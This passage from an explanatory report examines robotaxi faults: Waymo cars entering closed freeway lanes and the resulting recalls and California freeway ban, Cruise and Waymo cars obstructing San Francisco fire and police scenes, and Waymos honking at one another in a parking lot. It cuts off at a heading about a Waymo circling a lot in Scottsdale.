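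Say *R* is 5 and *Z* is 100. If the software puts the chance of a closure at 20%, the closed lane scores 20 and the car stays out. If it misreads the cones and puts the chance at 3%, the lane scores 3 and the car goes in. If engineers had set *Z* at only 4, the car would enter the lane even if the software were certain that it was closed. The numbers are invented, and real planning software weighs many more things. The model also suggests why software could choose a closed lane as an escape route, since the lane often has no traffic and the software looks for distance from other vehicles.

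The Cruise car's software, too, may have detected the cones on Golden Gate Avenue but given them too little weight. The photographs can't show whether it did.

Waymo's remedy addressed both faults. In the version of the report it submitted on 2 July, Waymo listed better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for them relative to other hazards, and a lower speed whenever a car detects that it may be inside one. The lower speed makes an entry less dangerous but does not prevent it. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and let remote staff do more for a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, started to return cars to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June had updated every car capable of driving itself.

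### Eleven more, and the California ban

Waymo's next count of these entries starts on 1 October. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes the second recall filing, 26E086. Between 1 October and 6 November there were at least eight more incidents. On 6 November Waymo changed its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", which in effect narrowed where the cars could drive so that they would come across fewer closures. Three days later, three Waymos entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

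On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) amended Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for testing as well as for carrying passengers. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment in them. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports the two incidents that the DMV cited. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction zone on U.S. Route 101, and a day later another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

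If both dates are right, the DMV's three cars of 5 November and the filing's three cars of 9 November were separate incidents, and the first is among the eight that Waymo counted up to 6 November.

By the time the order became public on 17 November, Waymo had also taken its driverless cars off freeways in its other markets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) lists the freeway markets as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) counts this as the second pause since freeway service began. Waymo's chronology also includes the April restriction but doesn't give its extent, so the count could be three.

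Waymo called the entries "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, and stressed that its cars had hurt nobody and hit nothing. The DMV called them recurring, and noted that the November entries came after an earlier restriction and after the corrections that followed May. The DMV has the better case, because Waymo had reported 24 entries of the same general kind in seven months and had said that all the cars it recalled in June had the defect. The lack of collisions is welcome, but 11 entries are too few to show whether it was due to good driving or luck.

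On 19 November Waymo filed the second recall, along with a separate one about police hand signals. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* quotes the company as saying that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it. Wilkins also quotes a phrase about "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The wording is close to June's, but this recall is broader. It covers 4,488 cars and includes the sixth-generation system as well as the fifth, so the error is not confined to the older design.

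Waymo had no final remedy when it filed. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company was still working on one at the end of November and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. It continued service on city streets and freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. California will lift its ban only when Waymo has shown the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

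### Why one update did not end the error

Without mileage figures, outsiders can't tell whether the June update worked. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, only a small drop. But the cars were under freeway restrictions for part of the spring, and Waymo has enlarged its fleet since. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) adds that in August it expanded its service area in the Bay Area, Sacramento and San Diego. If the cars drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, the rate per mile may have fallen a good deal. Still, the cars made the same error after the update, and there are good reasons why they would.

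One is that crews mark closures in many ways. The Phoenix cars missed signs at ramps, while the Bay Area cars drove between cones. Recognizing a sign at a ramp entrance is a different task from recognizing a line of cones at speed, so improving at one does little for the other. Crews may also use barrels, a truck with a flashing arrow, a row of flares or a single worker with a paddle. Cones also fall over or get pushed aside by other cars.

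Even a properly spaced line of cones is mostly open space. The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the federal standard for road signs and markings, advises that cones along a straight closure be no farther apart in feet than twice the speed limit in miles per hour. On a 65 mph freeway, that allows gaps of up to 130 feet, or about eight car lengths. People see the line as a barrier because they know what cones are for. Software that looks for open space will count the gaps as open unless it has learned to treat the line as a barrier too.

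The stored map shows the lane as open, which was correct on almost every previous trip. To recognize the closure, the software has to give more weight to a few small cones, which it may have detected only a moment ago, than to the map. A Fox News columnist rightly notes that even human drivers get confused when a familiar ramp is suddenly blocked. But confused drivers tend to slow down, and Waymo's defect report describes cars that kept driving at speed.

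Waymo can put planned closures on the map ahead of time, and its operational changes in April and June were partly meant to do this. That works as long as the road agency announces the closure and the crew keeps to the plan. If a crew starts an hour early or places its cones one exit further on, the map is wrong. The map also won't show a lane that police close after a crash, because that closure wasn't planned.

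Making the software more sensitive would also cause more false alarms. If engineers raised *Z* in the simple model above until almost any cone kept the car out of a lane, the car would react to cones that trucks had dropped or crews had left on the shoulder. A car that brakes hard or swerves at 65 mph for a stray cone endangers the traffic behind it. Stopping, a robotaxi's usual fallback when in doubt, is much riskier in a freeway lane than on a city street. Engineers therefore have to test any gain in caution about closures against the added false alarms, which can also kill people on a freeway.

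To leave a closed lane, a car has to get back past the cones that should have kept it out and merge with fast traffic. Waymo said on 2 July that its remedy for the first recall was to slow the car and give remote staff more to do. According to the second recall, cars still continued driving in the closed lane, so that part of the error also remained.

Keeping driverless cars off freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, as long as the restriction holds. It doesn't address errors around cones on city streets, where Waymo's cars still drive past paving crews and where the Cruise car sank into wet concrete.

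## Robotaxis at fire and police scenes

Unlike a paving crew, a fire crew often has no time to put out cones before cars arrive. It stops in the middle of a street, runs a hose across the lanes and leaves nearby drivers to work out where they can still go. From about April 2022, the San Francisco Fire Department told its crews to write down what robotaxis did at these scenes. The firefighters had no access to the cars' logs, so their reports can't establish causes. But the reports describe dozens of failures, some of them similar enough to count as error modes.

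### What the department counted

Darius Luttropp, the department's deputy chief of operations, explained the reporting rule in a sworn statement that San Francisco (2023) attached to its request to put the August vote on hold. Crews were to fill in a form whenever a robotaxi changed what they would normally have done or did something they thought dangerous. Only firefighters can open the form, and every report goes up the chain of command to Luttropp. At first crews used the department's general "Unusual Occurrence" form. On 5 June 2023 the department introduced a separate form for robotaxis because it was getting so many reports about them.

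By the start of May 2023, the local news site Mission Local (2023) had obtained about 15 reports. In a later article, Mission Local (2023) counted 55 by 8 August. The city's filing, which covers the period to 11 August, mentions nearly 60. Only three of the reports in the filing describe events in 2022.

Larger fleets and more daytime driving probably explain part of the rise, but crews also became more diligent about reporting incidents. A senior officer noted on a 26 April report that he was telling battalion chiefs to make sure their crews wrote them up, because he believed many went unrecorded.

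Luttropp thinks the total is still too low, because crews at a fire have more urgent work than filing reports. But at least four incidents appear twice in the filing, and not every report concerns an emergency or even a driverless car. In one, a Cruise car that had stopped at a corner slowed a fire truck on its way to an alarm. The officer on the truck saw a man in the driver's seat, who smiled and waved but did not move.

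About two thirds of the incidents involve Cruise, and nearly all the rest involve Waymo. Cruise had more cars out at night, so the ratio doesn't show that its software was worse.

### Five kinds of interference

At a CPUC hearing on 7 August 2023, the city's officials sorted the reports into five categories. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023) lists the categories without examples, but the reports contain many.

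- **Blocking travel to an emergency.** On 5 April 2022, shortly after 4 a.m., an engine on its way to a fire met a garbage truck in its lane. It would normally have gone around, but a Cruise car came the other way and stopped exactly beside the truck. The engine was stuck until the garbage collector ran back and moved his truck.
- **Blocking a station.** On 7 June 2023 a Waymo stopped in front of a firehouse as the crew was leaving for a medical call, and it took more than eight minutes to get the car into manual mode. Two days earlier another Waymo had blocked the same doors, and its passenger had got out and walked away.
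- **Driving into an operation.** On 5 August 2023 a Waymo turned into a street where a car was burning and stopped between the fire and the engine. Firefighters had to carry a hose full of water around it.
- **Contact or near contact with crews and equipment.** On 9 May 2023 a Cruise car drove over hoses outside a station during a drill and damaged fittings that feed several smaller hoses from one large one. In July another nearly hit a firefighter who was guiding a truck back into its station, and it never slowed down.
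- **Unpredictable movement.** On 21 March 2023 a Waymo moved over to let a battalion chief's car pass, then turned back toward its rear bumper and seemed to accelerate.

The categories describe what happened to the crew, not what went wrong in the car. A car may block a station because it is letting a passenger out or because the engine's flashing lights have made it stop, and an engineer would have to fix those two faults differently. Still, the city labeled the first two categories "stops" and the other three "driving", which is useful because a car that stops in front of a siren has usually detected something, while one that passes a firefighter without slowing may have detected nothing.

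Much of this is also illegal. California law requires drivers to yield to emergency vehicles with lights and sirens on, and forbids stopping within 15 feet of a fire station driveway or driving over a fire hose. A human driver who fails to yield pays $490 and gets a point on their license. In 2023 San Francisco's police could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation, because the citation counts as a kind of arrest under the procedure and requires a driver's signature.

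### The officer and the flare, 9 February 2023

In the best-known encounter, an empty Waymo drove into the middle of an emergency scene in the Sunset District, where a garage had exploded and caught fire, apparently because someone was making drugs in it. At least one person had died. Mission Local describes the footage from a police officer's body camera in detail.

The officer told the Waymo to stay and set a lit road flare in front of it, but it kept inching toward a water line that the firefighters had just filled. He radioed for someone to disable the car, adding, "I don't trust this AI." Eventually the police got it into park in the middle of the intersection, where the officer decided it made a decent barricade.

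Mission Local concluded that the car could not recognize a fire hose. That may be right, but the creeping suggests a more complicated failure, because a car that had detected nothing in its way would have had no reason to crawl. An earlier report shows this more clearly. In June 2022, a driverless car on Anza Street stopped completely at hoses lying across the road, then accelerated to 10 or 15 mph and drove over them. Something made it stop, but either the software gave that too little weight to keep the car there, or it reclassified the hoses as harmless after a few seconds. Waymo's later recall over flooded roads described a similar weakness, in which cars slowed for water but did not always stop.

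The flare is a clearer case. Even a driver who has never read a rule about flares knows that a man lighting one in front of her car wants her to stay put. The software would need to have learned this, and also that the instruction takes priority over a path it has classified as clear.

### Caution tape and wires on Clay Street, 21 March 2023

A windstorm brought down trees all over San Francisco that day, and on Clay Street they pulled down the overhead wires of the city's trolley buses. The transit agency cut the power. The crew of Engine 41 closed several blocks with caution tape and sandwich boards because the wires still hung low across the road.

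Just before 10 p.m. the crew found two empty Cruise cars in the intersection of Clay and Leavenworth. According to the officer's report in San Francisco's filing, the cars had driven through the tape at one end of the block and hit a low wire, which caught on their rooftop equipment. They kept going uphill, through a second line of tape, until the rising street pulled the wire tight and they stopped. Two Cruise employees had to take over and back the cars down half a block to slacken the wire.

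If Cruise had an explanation, it isn't public. Thin objects are hard for lidar to detect. If a sensor's beams are a tenth of a degree apart, the gap between them is about 5 centimeters at a distance of 30 meters. Caution tape is about 7 or 8 centimeters wide, so one or two rows of beams will hit it. A wire 1 centimeter thick falls between the rows about four times in five. Software that discards faint, scattered returns as noise could easily discard those from both the tape and the wire.

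This doesn't excuse the cars' response to the sandwich boards, which are large and solid. The cars evidently avoided hitting them hard or pushed past them, but either way they did not treat the block as closed. Both cars, one after the other, made the same error as the robotaxis among the cones on the freeway, as one would expect from cars with the same software. Most strangely, they then dragged a cable for half a block, apparently without the software detecting it, where a human driver would have heard the cable snag on the roof and got out.

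As the officer pointed out, the episode would have been far more dangerous if the wire had been live. The power was off because the fire crew had requested it, not because of anything the cars did.

### The ladder on Post Street, 14 July 2023

Truck 5 arrived at 3:50 a.m. at an apartment building full of people, with flames coming out of a top-floor window. A Cruise car was stopped in the middle of the street with its hazard lights on, blocking both spots where the crew could have raised the truck's long ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then parked on the far side of the street, where they could not use the ladder. The car drove off once the truck was out of its way.

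Luttropp says a fire in San Francisco can double in size in a minute. At that rate it grows by about 40% in 30 seconds. The lost ladder position probably mattered more, though it's unclear from the report whether anyone inside needed it.

In several other reports, too, the car moved after responders had moved their own vehicles or switched off their warning lights. On 4 May 2023 a driverless car blocked a fire engine in front of a station and stayed there until the engine had backed inside again. Five days later a Waymo kept a fire truck from backing into its station, and pulled over only after the truck had driven off around the block. On 15 June a Waymo stopped on Interstate 280 in front of an engine with its lights on, and the crew switched the lights off to get it moving. In August police officers at a crash switched off their warning lights and moved a patrol car so that a Cruise car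 could turn and leave.

In these cases, the two vehicles seem to have been waiting for each other to move. A driver who hears a siren is supposed to pull over to the right and stop until the emergency vehicle has passed. That works when a fire truck needs to get past. On Post Street the truck needed the spot where the car was standing, so stopping kept the car in the way, and it stayed there until the crew gave up. This explanation is an inference from the reports. It fits the station cases well but doesn't explain the cars that drove over hoses.

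### Getting someone on the line

A firefighter can tell a human driver to back up without leaving the cab, but to move a robotaxi, firefighters had to knock on the window, wait for it to roll down, and talk to customer service, who then involved remote assistance or sent a crew. On 26 April 2023, a Cruise car stopped behind an engine on Pine Street, where a ladder truck needed to park. Firefighters pounded on the windows for a couple of minutes before one opened. A representative apologized for the "inconvenience", but the car still did not move right away.

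Waymo staff speaking remotely with firefighters sometimes did not know what their cars could do. On Noe Street in May, a Waymo representative told a battalion chief that only a human on site could move the car and that help was about three minutes away. Meanwhile, the car rolled forward a few feet, reversed to the end of the block, made a three-point turn and drove away. In another incident, a Waymo's window began to close while a firefighter was still leaning in and talking to the attendant.

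Crews improvised ways to keep the cars from moving. A block wedged under the wheels held a Cruise car in April, but a Waymo drove over one in June. One firefighter smashed a Cruise car's window to stop it. On 28 July, three weeks after the Week of Cone, firefighters at Station 5 put a traffic cone on the hood of a Cruise car that had come too close to their truck. The company's representative asked them to remove it so that staff could move the car remotely, but the officer left it on until a Cruise employee arrived. The request is about the closest thing in the public record to confirmation from Cruise that a cone held its cars in place, although it doesn't show why.

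Emergency crews' access to the cars seems to have improved a little. In late April Waymo refused to let a firefighter move one of its cars off a narrow street. In August the crew at the burning car put a Waymo in manual mode and drove it away themselves.

### What the companies said, and whether the cars delayed care

Cruise told Mission Local that it was constantly improving its technology and had "a great relationship" with the fire department. Fire officials agreed about the relationship, but one said the companies did "not have a good product" despite trying hard to be good partners. At the August hearing, Waymo said it had trained more than 900 of San Francisco's police officers and firefighters, and it offered them a dedicated phone line and a QR code for reaching its staff quickly.

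Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson and colleagues replied that the training did not address the problems crews were having, and that separate courses for every company were a burden. They have a point, since training firefighters does not teach a car to recognize caution tape. Nicholson said more bluntly that "it is not our job to babysit their vehicles."

The companies disclosed little about the causes. According to the city, both blamed errors by their remote advisers when they reviewed a sample of incidents with officials. The city's account doesn't identify the incidents.

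The reports include many cases of robotaxis holding up fire crews and fewer of them delaying medical help. On 15 June, a Waymo stopped on narrow Julian Avenue in front of a rescue unit on its way to a medical call. The unit had to back out and take another street, which delayed it by about four minutes. On 24 June, another Waymo blocked an engine, which had to back out of an alley to reach an unconscious person with abnormal breathing.

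The reports do not show that the delay harmed anyone, which is the third claim. In at least two cases a battalion chief had canceled the call before the blocked crew could get there. Mission Local wrote in the spring that no fire victim had suffered because of the cars, and none of the later reports in the city's filing describes such a case. But a crew's report ends when the crew's part in the incident does, and nobody followed the patients afterwards to see whether four minutes had mattered. Luttropp argues that one minute can be life-threatening in a cardiac arrest, which is true in general but doesn't show whether the delay harmed any particular patient.

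Cruise testified that it had to retrieve a car in 177 cases, which took 14 minutes on average to resolve. The city objected that Cruise had not said when it started measuring, but even if the average is accurate, 14 minutes is a long time for a car to block a fire station.

Human drivers block fire engines too. The garbage truck in the first report had a driver, and double-parked cars narrowed the street in another. The worst hose accident in Luttropp's statement involved an ordinary car. The hose caught on its axle and knocked down a firefighter, who suffered a brain injury. The city offered no comparable count for human drivers, so the reports can't show that robotaxis were worse per mile. They do support Luttropp's narrower complaint that human drivers almost always move when a firefighter tells them to.

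### Why these scenes are hard

Most of what a car must obey on an ordinary street is fixed and mapped, such as lane lines, signs and signals. At a fire, a driver may have to cross the center line, back up a one-way street or go through a red light solely because a person in the road directs them to.

To follow that person, the software has to detect her, recognize her as an officer or a firefighter, decide that her gesture is meant for this car, and interpret it. If it got each of those four steps right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all four right only 81% of the time. Darkness, smoke and a flashlight instead of an open hand make every step harder. After the March storm, a crew clearing a fallen tree tried to slow two approaching Waymos by shining a lamp at them. The cars stopped at the last moment, only a few feet away. A human driver would have taken the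 lamp as a warning even without knowing who was holding it.

Software that obeyed anyone who waved would be easy to abuse, though. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, raises the case of somebody who isn't a police officer waving a car through a red light. The cone protest had already shown how quickly people find a signal that works on every car in a fleet. So engineers have to make cars that respond to strangers' gestures but can also reject them. Human drivers decide which gestures to trust mostly by looking at the uniform, the situation and the face.

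Robotaxi software usually falls back on stopping, which makes things worse in front of a fire engine. If the car considers only its own chance of hitting something, it will always rate stopping as safest, because its sensors can't detect the person waiting for help several streets away. One report suggests a better rule, which is to avoid the scene. After two Cruise cars called Jingle and Milky Way met head-on beside a fire engine and froze, the officer proposed that the company program its cars to go around the block, as most people do.

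### An officer out of view, 8 May 2026

Three years later the same difficulty led to a collision and a recall. According to AutoSpies (2026), which summarizes the recall filing (26E087), officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection on 8 May 2026 when one of them signaled a Waymo to stop. The car stopped, but cross traffic then briefly hid the officer from its sensors. The intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

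The press accounts don't report whether anyone was hurt. Like the recall over closed lanes, this one covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times, almost two weeks before it filed the recall on the 19th. The cars therefore drove with the defect for at least four months after the crash, and some for up to six. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a spokesperson who called both recall filings "standard steps" in the company's approach to safety.

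The car had detected the officer, recognized the gesture and complied, which was the hard part. It then failed to do something people find easy, which was to keep complying for a few seconds while a truck passed between them.

Each time the software replans, it can account for a stop sign hidden behind a bus because the sign is on its map, but an officer's raised hand is not. Unless the software stores the officer's order as a fact about the intersection, separate from the image of the officer, it loses the order when the officer is no longer visible. If the intersection is clear, the next plan then includes no reason to wait.

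The public accounts leave open whether the software never stored the officer's order, dropped it too early, or kept it but let a clear path outweigh it, so it may be wrong to say that the car forgot. The repair depends on which of these happened. If the software never stored the order, engineers have to add a memory. If it dropped the order, they have to choose when an order should expire. An order that expired after two seconds would cause the same crash again, while one that lasted until the officer waved the car on would leave the car stopped at the junction if the officer left without doing so. A sensible rule would hold the car until someone releases it or until its sensors have an unobstructed view of where the officer stood and detect no one there.

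The other vehicle was also hidden, and the robotaxi moved as if nothing were there. Both errors come from treating anything the sensors can't currently detect as absent, which a careful driver edging out past a parked truck knows not to do.

Waymo had already recalled its cars for a similar failure, in which they also stopped correctly and then set off too soon. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again while its red lights were still on or its stop arm was still out.

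### The traffic break, 6 November 2026

On the day Waymo finished the update, one of its cars tried to get around a traffic break in the San Francisco area. In a traffic break, Hogan explains, one or more Highway Patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody behind can pass, which gives crews ahead time to clear debris or a wreck. The Waymo briefly used the shoulder, according to AutoSpies, and the patrol held it back. The incident was one of those behind California's freeway ban.

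The update could hardly have helped, since it concerned officers who direct traffic by hand at intersections. A traffic break involves no hand signals, cones or signs. The patrol car's movement is the only instruction, and software that has not learned the maneuver may treat the car as a slow vehicle with free space beside it. Waymo has not said publicly how its software interpreted the patrol car.

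Hogan admits that his own first traffic break confused him, so this situation would trouble a competent driver, at least one new to California. He did not know the rule, but he could tell that the officer swerving in front of him with the police car's lights on did not want him to pass, so he slowed down and stayed behind. The Waymo encountered the same signals but tried to find a way through, toward whatever the patrol was keeping traffic away from.

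## The Waymo cars that honked at each other at night

At the end of July 2024, Waymo began parking its cars between rides in a lot in San Francisco's South of Market neighborhood. Within days the empty cars were honking at one another, often at four in the morning. The noise disturbed people trying to sleep in the apartment buildings next door, whereas the earlier cases affected drivers and fire crews on the road.

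### What the neighbors heard

Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lives beside the lot, gave the start date as 28 July in The Verge's *A nightly Waymo robotaxi parking lot honkfest is waking San Francisco neighbors*. Waymo seemed to take over part of the lot that day and the rest later. Christopher Cherry, who lives in the building next door, remembered "a couple of honks here and there" before the honking got worse as more cars arrived. In NBC Bay Area's *San Francisco neighbors say repeated Waymo honking is keeping them up*, he said it happened every day and was worst at around 4 a.m. and in the evening rush hour. He counted more than a dozen bursts one Thursday while working from home.

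Waymo's first statement said that its cars "may briefly honk" in its parking lots. In the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, Randol White, another neighbor, objected to the word "briefly" because he heard the horns several times a day and at all hours. He had at first welcomed the cars as an improvement on the baseball crowds that used to park there. He was most frustrated that he had nobody to go down and talk to.

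On 5 August Tung pointed a webcam at the lot and began a round-the-clock livestream with relaxing music, which drew viewers from as far as Europe. The stream is the best evidence of what happened because it recorded the quiet periods as well as the honking. The lot was quiet with three cars in it. When it filled up, usually at about 4 a.m., the honking could last up to an hour. Residents' videos show cars filing in and trying to back into spaces while other Waymos nearby honk.

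Just Auto reports that the cars seemed to leave for their charging depot at about 4 a.m., but Tung described the lot filling up at that hour. Both may be right, because she also said that cars came back or left to charge in the early morning. Either way, many cars were maneuvering at once in a small space.

### Waymo's explanation

By mid-August, Waymo had explained the honking. A spokesperson quoted in *Self-Driving Waymos Keep Honking At Each Other* (Kothari, 2024) said the company had recently added a feature to prevent minor bumps "by honking if other cars get too close while reversing toward us". The spokesperson said it was working well on the streets, but that Waymo "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often" in its own lots.

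The feature makes sense on a street. Kothari's article includes a video of a Waymo at a red light honking at a garbage truck that is backing toward it. A stopped car with traffic behind it can do little else to avoid a truck whose driver hasn't seen it. *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess* (Pena, 2024) reports that Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, said the company wanted to reduce even collisions that were not its cars' fault.

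According to NBC Bay Area's summary of his explanation, the cars in the lot didn't recognize one another as Waymos, so they honked as they would have at human drivers.

This explanation comes from the company and no regulator's filing supports it, but it is more convincing than most such statements. If it is correct, the horns should sound when a car backs up near other Waymos, and the noise should grow as the lot fills. The videos and the neighbors' accounts show both.

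### Two cars and one rule

Suppose car A is reversing into a space and car B is standing behind it, waiting to get past.

1. A backs up, and the gap between the two cars shrinks.
2. B's software detects a vehicle reversing toward it at close range and sounds the horn.
3. A continues to park. Its software plans from what its own sensors detect, and they have detected B all along, so the horn adds nothing.
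4. A is still close to B. If it has to pull forward and back up again to fit the space, the gap shrinks again and B honks again.

Waymo has not said how its software responds to horns, so the third step is an inference. The loop doesn't depend much on that step, though. If A stopped whenever another car honked, it would be half in the space, still in B's way, and would set off the horn again when it started moving.

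Mogg writes in *Waymo's honking robocars finally fall silent* that a Waymo backing into a space also seemed to set off any parked Waymos nearby. In an invented example, each car needs three backward moves to park, and three Waymos, including the two parked on either side of the space, honk once at each move. That makes nine honks per arriving car. If thirty cars arrive within an hour, the neighbors hear 270 honks, or about one every 13 seconds. The first few arrivals would set off fewer parked cars, but the example shows how a rule that permits only one honk at a time can still keep a building's residents awake.

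If a person were driving either car, the exchange would end quickly. A driver in A would hear the horn, brake and look round. A driver in B might honk once, then realize that A was only parking, and wait. DeMattia (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Keep Waking Up Neighbors With 4 AM Honking Spree*, compares the cars to city drivers honking about one another's parking. The comparison fits a single honk, but a person would not keep honking for an hour at a row of empty cars.

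A horn is useful only if it changes what somebody does. Waymo designed the honking feature to warn distracted people, but there were usually none in the lot.

### Faults that exist only between copies

The honking fault appears only when the other vehicle runs the same software. The Waymos that drove into closed freeway lanes also shared a fault, but any one of them could have made that error on its own. A single Waymo in an empty lot would have parked without honking, and one beside a human driver would have usefully honked once or twice. Each car follows its rule, so an engineer who examined any one car's log would find that it had correctly honked at a vehicle that was too close.

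Something similar may have happened when the two Cruise cars came face to face beside a fire engine and froze, though the cause has not been disclosed. If each car was waiting for the other to move, neither would have moved, although each would have got past a human driver who waved it through.

Cars running the same software can also cause trouble without reacting to one another, by making the same choice. In 2021, when Waymo still had people behind the wheel, its cars kept turning up in one quiet San Francisco neighborhood. A resident quoted in GBH's *Self-driving Waymo cars gather in a San Francisco neighborhood, confusing residents* (2021) said there could be 50 on some days. Waymo attributed this to one-way streets and to residential streets that the city discourages drivers from using as shortcuts. The route was probably sensible for any one car, but human drivers would have spread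 out over several streets because they know different routes and have different habits. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* reports similar crowding in 2026, when a dozen or more Waymos gathered in an Atlanta cul-de-sac.

The chance of such faults grows faster than the fleet does. If the cars drive the same streets at the same hours, a fleet ten times as large has a hundred times as many meetings between Waymos, because there are ten times as many cars and each meets other Waymos ten times as often. Waymo's San Francisco fleet grew almost fivefold between the summer of 2023 and 2026, which would mean about 23 times as many meetings. The real increase is probably smaller, since Waymo has also enlarged the area it serves. In Waymo's own parking lots, though, nearly every car that a Waymo meets is another Waymo.

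### The first update and the second

Waymo sent out a software update in the week of 12 August, and the cars stopped honking inside the lot. But on the first night several missed the entrance and drove into a cul-de-sac beside Tung's building, where they backed up and honked. The Verge's *Waymo's robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake* reports that Waymo then barred its cars from the cul-de-sac and held an ice cream social for the residents. A few quiet days followed.

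That weekend so many cars returned at once that a line formed in the street. One of them reversed toward the car behind it, which honked and backed up to make room, causing the next car to do the same, and so on down the line. This is the two-car loop with more cars. If every car in a line of ten gives way like this, one car's reversal sets off nine honks and moves nine more cars backward. The reversing is slightly more worrying than the noise because it happens on a public street.

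The Verge concluded from this behavior that the first update worked only inside the lot, which seems right. The update apparently stopped the honking where people had complained, but the rule that made one Waymo honk at another still applied a few yards away.

On Monday, 19 August, Nihalani joined Tung's livestream, apologized and answered questions. Waymo had made another change by then, but accounts differ on how many updates there were. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports at least two before the weekend's honking, while Mogg describes a second one after it. The two accounts agree if the ban on the cul-de-sac counts as an update.

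The accounts also differ on how widely the last change applied. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* says that Waymo had updated all its taxis, which suggests the fix works everywhere. NBC Bay Area says the changes prevent honking in and around this lot. Pena reports that Waymo would like a feature that identifies other Waymos, so the August fix probably did not include one. If so, Waymo had stopped the noise without removing its cause, and the cars could start honking at each other again wherever the horn rule still applied.

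The lot went quiet. Tung said there was no honking on Sunday night, and on Monday she and other residents said it had stopped. One night is thin evidence, since an earlier fix had lasted only a few days. But Tung's camera was still running, and she had shown she would report any further noise. When the old footage spread again in November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces* warned readers not to mistake it for a new event.

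Neighbors had been complaining to Waymo since July, some through its support page. Tung said the company responded only after residents started livestreams and talked to reporters, though she credited it with fixing the problem quickly after that.

### How a test could have caught it

The obvious test of the horn feature is to have someone back a car toward a stopped Waymo. The Waymo honks, the driver stops, and the feature passes. It would also pass with a truck or in the rain, because the fault is in what happens when nobody reacts to the honk.

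Engineers also test driving software by replaying recorded street scenes. The other vehicles in a replay usually repeat what they did in the recording, regardless of what the tested software does, so a recorded garbage truck can't start honking back or reverse into a line of Waymos. To find the honking loop in simulation, engineers would have to run the same live software in every car.

A real test would also have been easy, because Waymo had the cars and the lot and didn't need to involve the public. It could have switched on the new feature and sent a few dozen cars back to the lot together, at the hour when they normally return. It needed that many because a few cars can find spaces well apart. They had to arrive together because cars that trickle in one by one never form a line in the street, which is the situation the first update failed to cover. The feature was a success judged by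 collisions, and a few extra honks would hardly stand out in daytime traffic, so the test had to take place at night with somebody listening.

A webcam in a window did this job within days, after the feature was already in use.

### Reversing beeps in Santa Monica

Waymo has had a longer dispute over a different noise in Santa Monica. Neighbors of two charging lots on Broadway complained about the beeps the cars make when reversing, along with humming, lights and workers talking at night. *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times opinion column, moves from cars that "honk like geese" at bedtime straight to the Santa Monica lots, so readers could easily mistake the two problems for one.

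The reversing beep has a different purpose from the horn. Electric cars are very quiet at low speed, so NHTSA's *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2016) set a minimum sound for them to reduce crashes with pedestrians, especially blind people. A car that reverses alone in an empty lot still beeps, so the beeping doesn't come from identical cars reacting to each other. It is useful in the lots because contractors on foot clean and service the cars there. It became a problem because Waymo put 56 cars that must beep next to people's bedrooms and ran the lots all night.

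When a resident started a petition in spring 2025, the city said that federal rules prevented it from acting, according to ABC7's *Petition calls on Waymo to cut down noise at SoCal charging station* (2025). By early August, Waymo had turned the beeps down. Hall's *Waymo reduces noise inside local storage depots* (2025) reports that it did so in consultation with federal regulators, and only for cars driving themselves inside its depots.

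That did not satisfy the neighbors or the city. In November 2025 the city council voted 6–0 to order the lots to close overnight. Waymo refused and sued, and the city countersued a week later. On 27 July 2026 Judge Bradley Phillips ordered Waymo to stop using the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. He rejected Waymo's argument that noise within the legal decibel limit could not be a nuisance, the Los Angeles Times reports. He accepted that the parties had tried to reduce the disturbance but found that their efforts had not been "sufficiently successful", according to Fox LA's *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations*.

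According to *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica* in the Santa Monica Daily Press, Waymo alleges in a lawsuit that certain people honked late at night and used smoke detectors to imitate the sound of its cars.

Waymo appealed, and in September the appeal court suspended the order while it considers the appeal. Hall (2026), in *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*, writes that the court "overturned" the earlier ruling, but the order he quotes only suspends it. The lots can therefore operate overnight during the appeal, and the courts have not yet decided whether the noise is a nuisance.

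## The Waymo car that circled a parking lot

The honking Waymos in San Francisco set one another off, but that December a Waymo in Arizona got into a loop on its own, circling a parking lot with a passenger who had a plane to catch.

### Eight laps in Scottsdale

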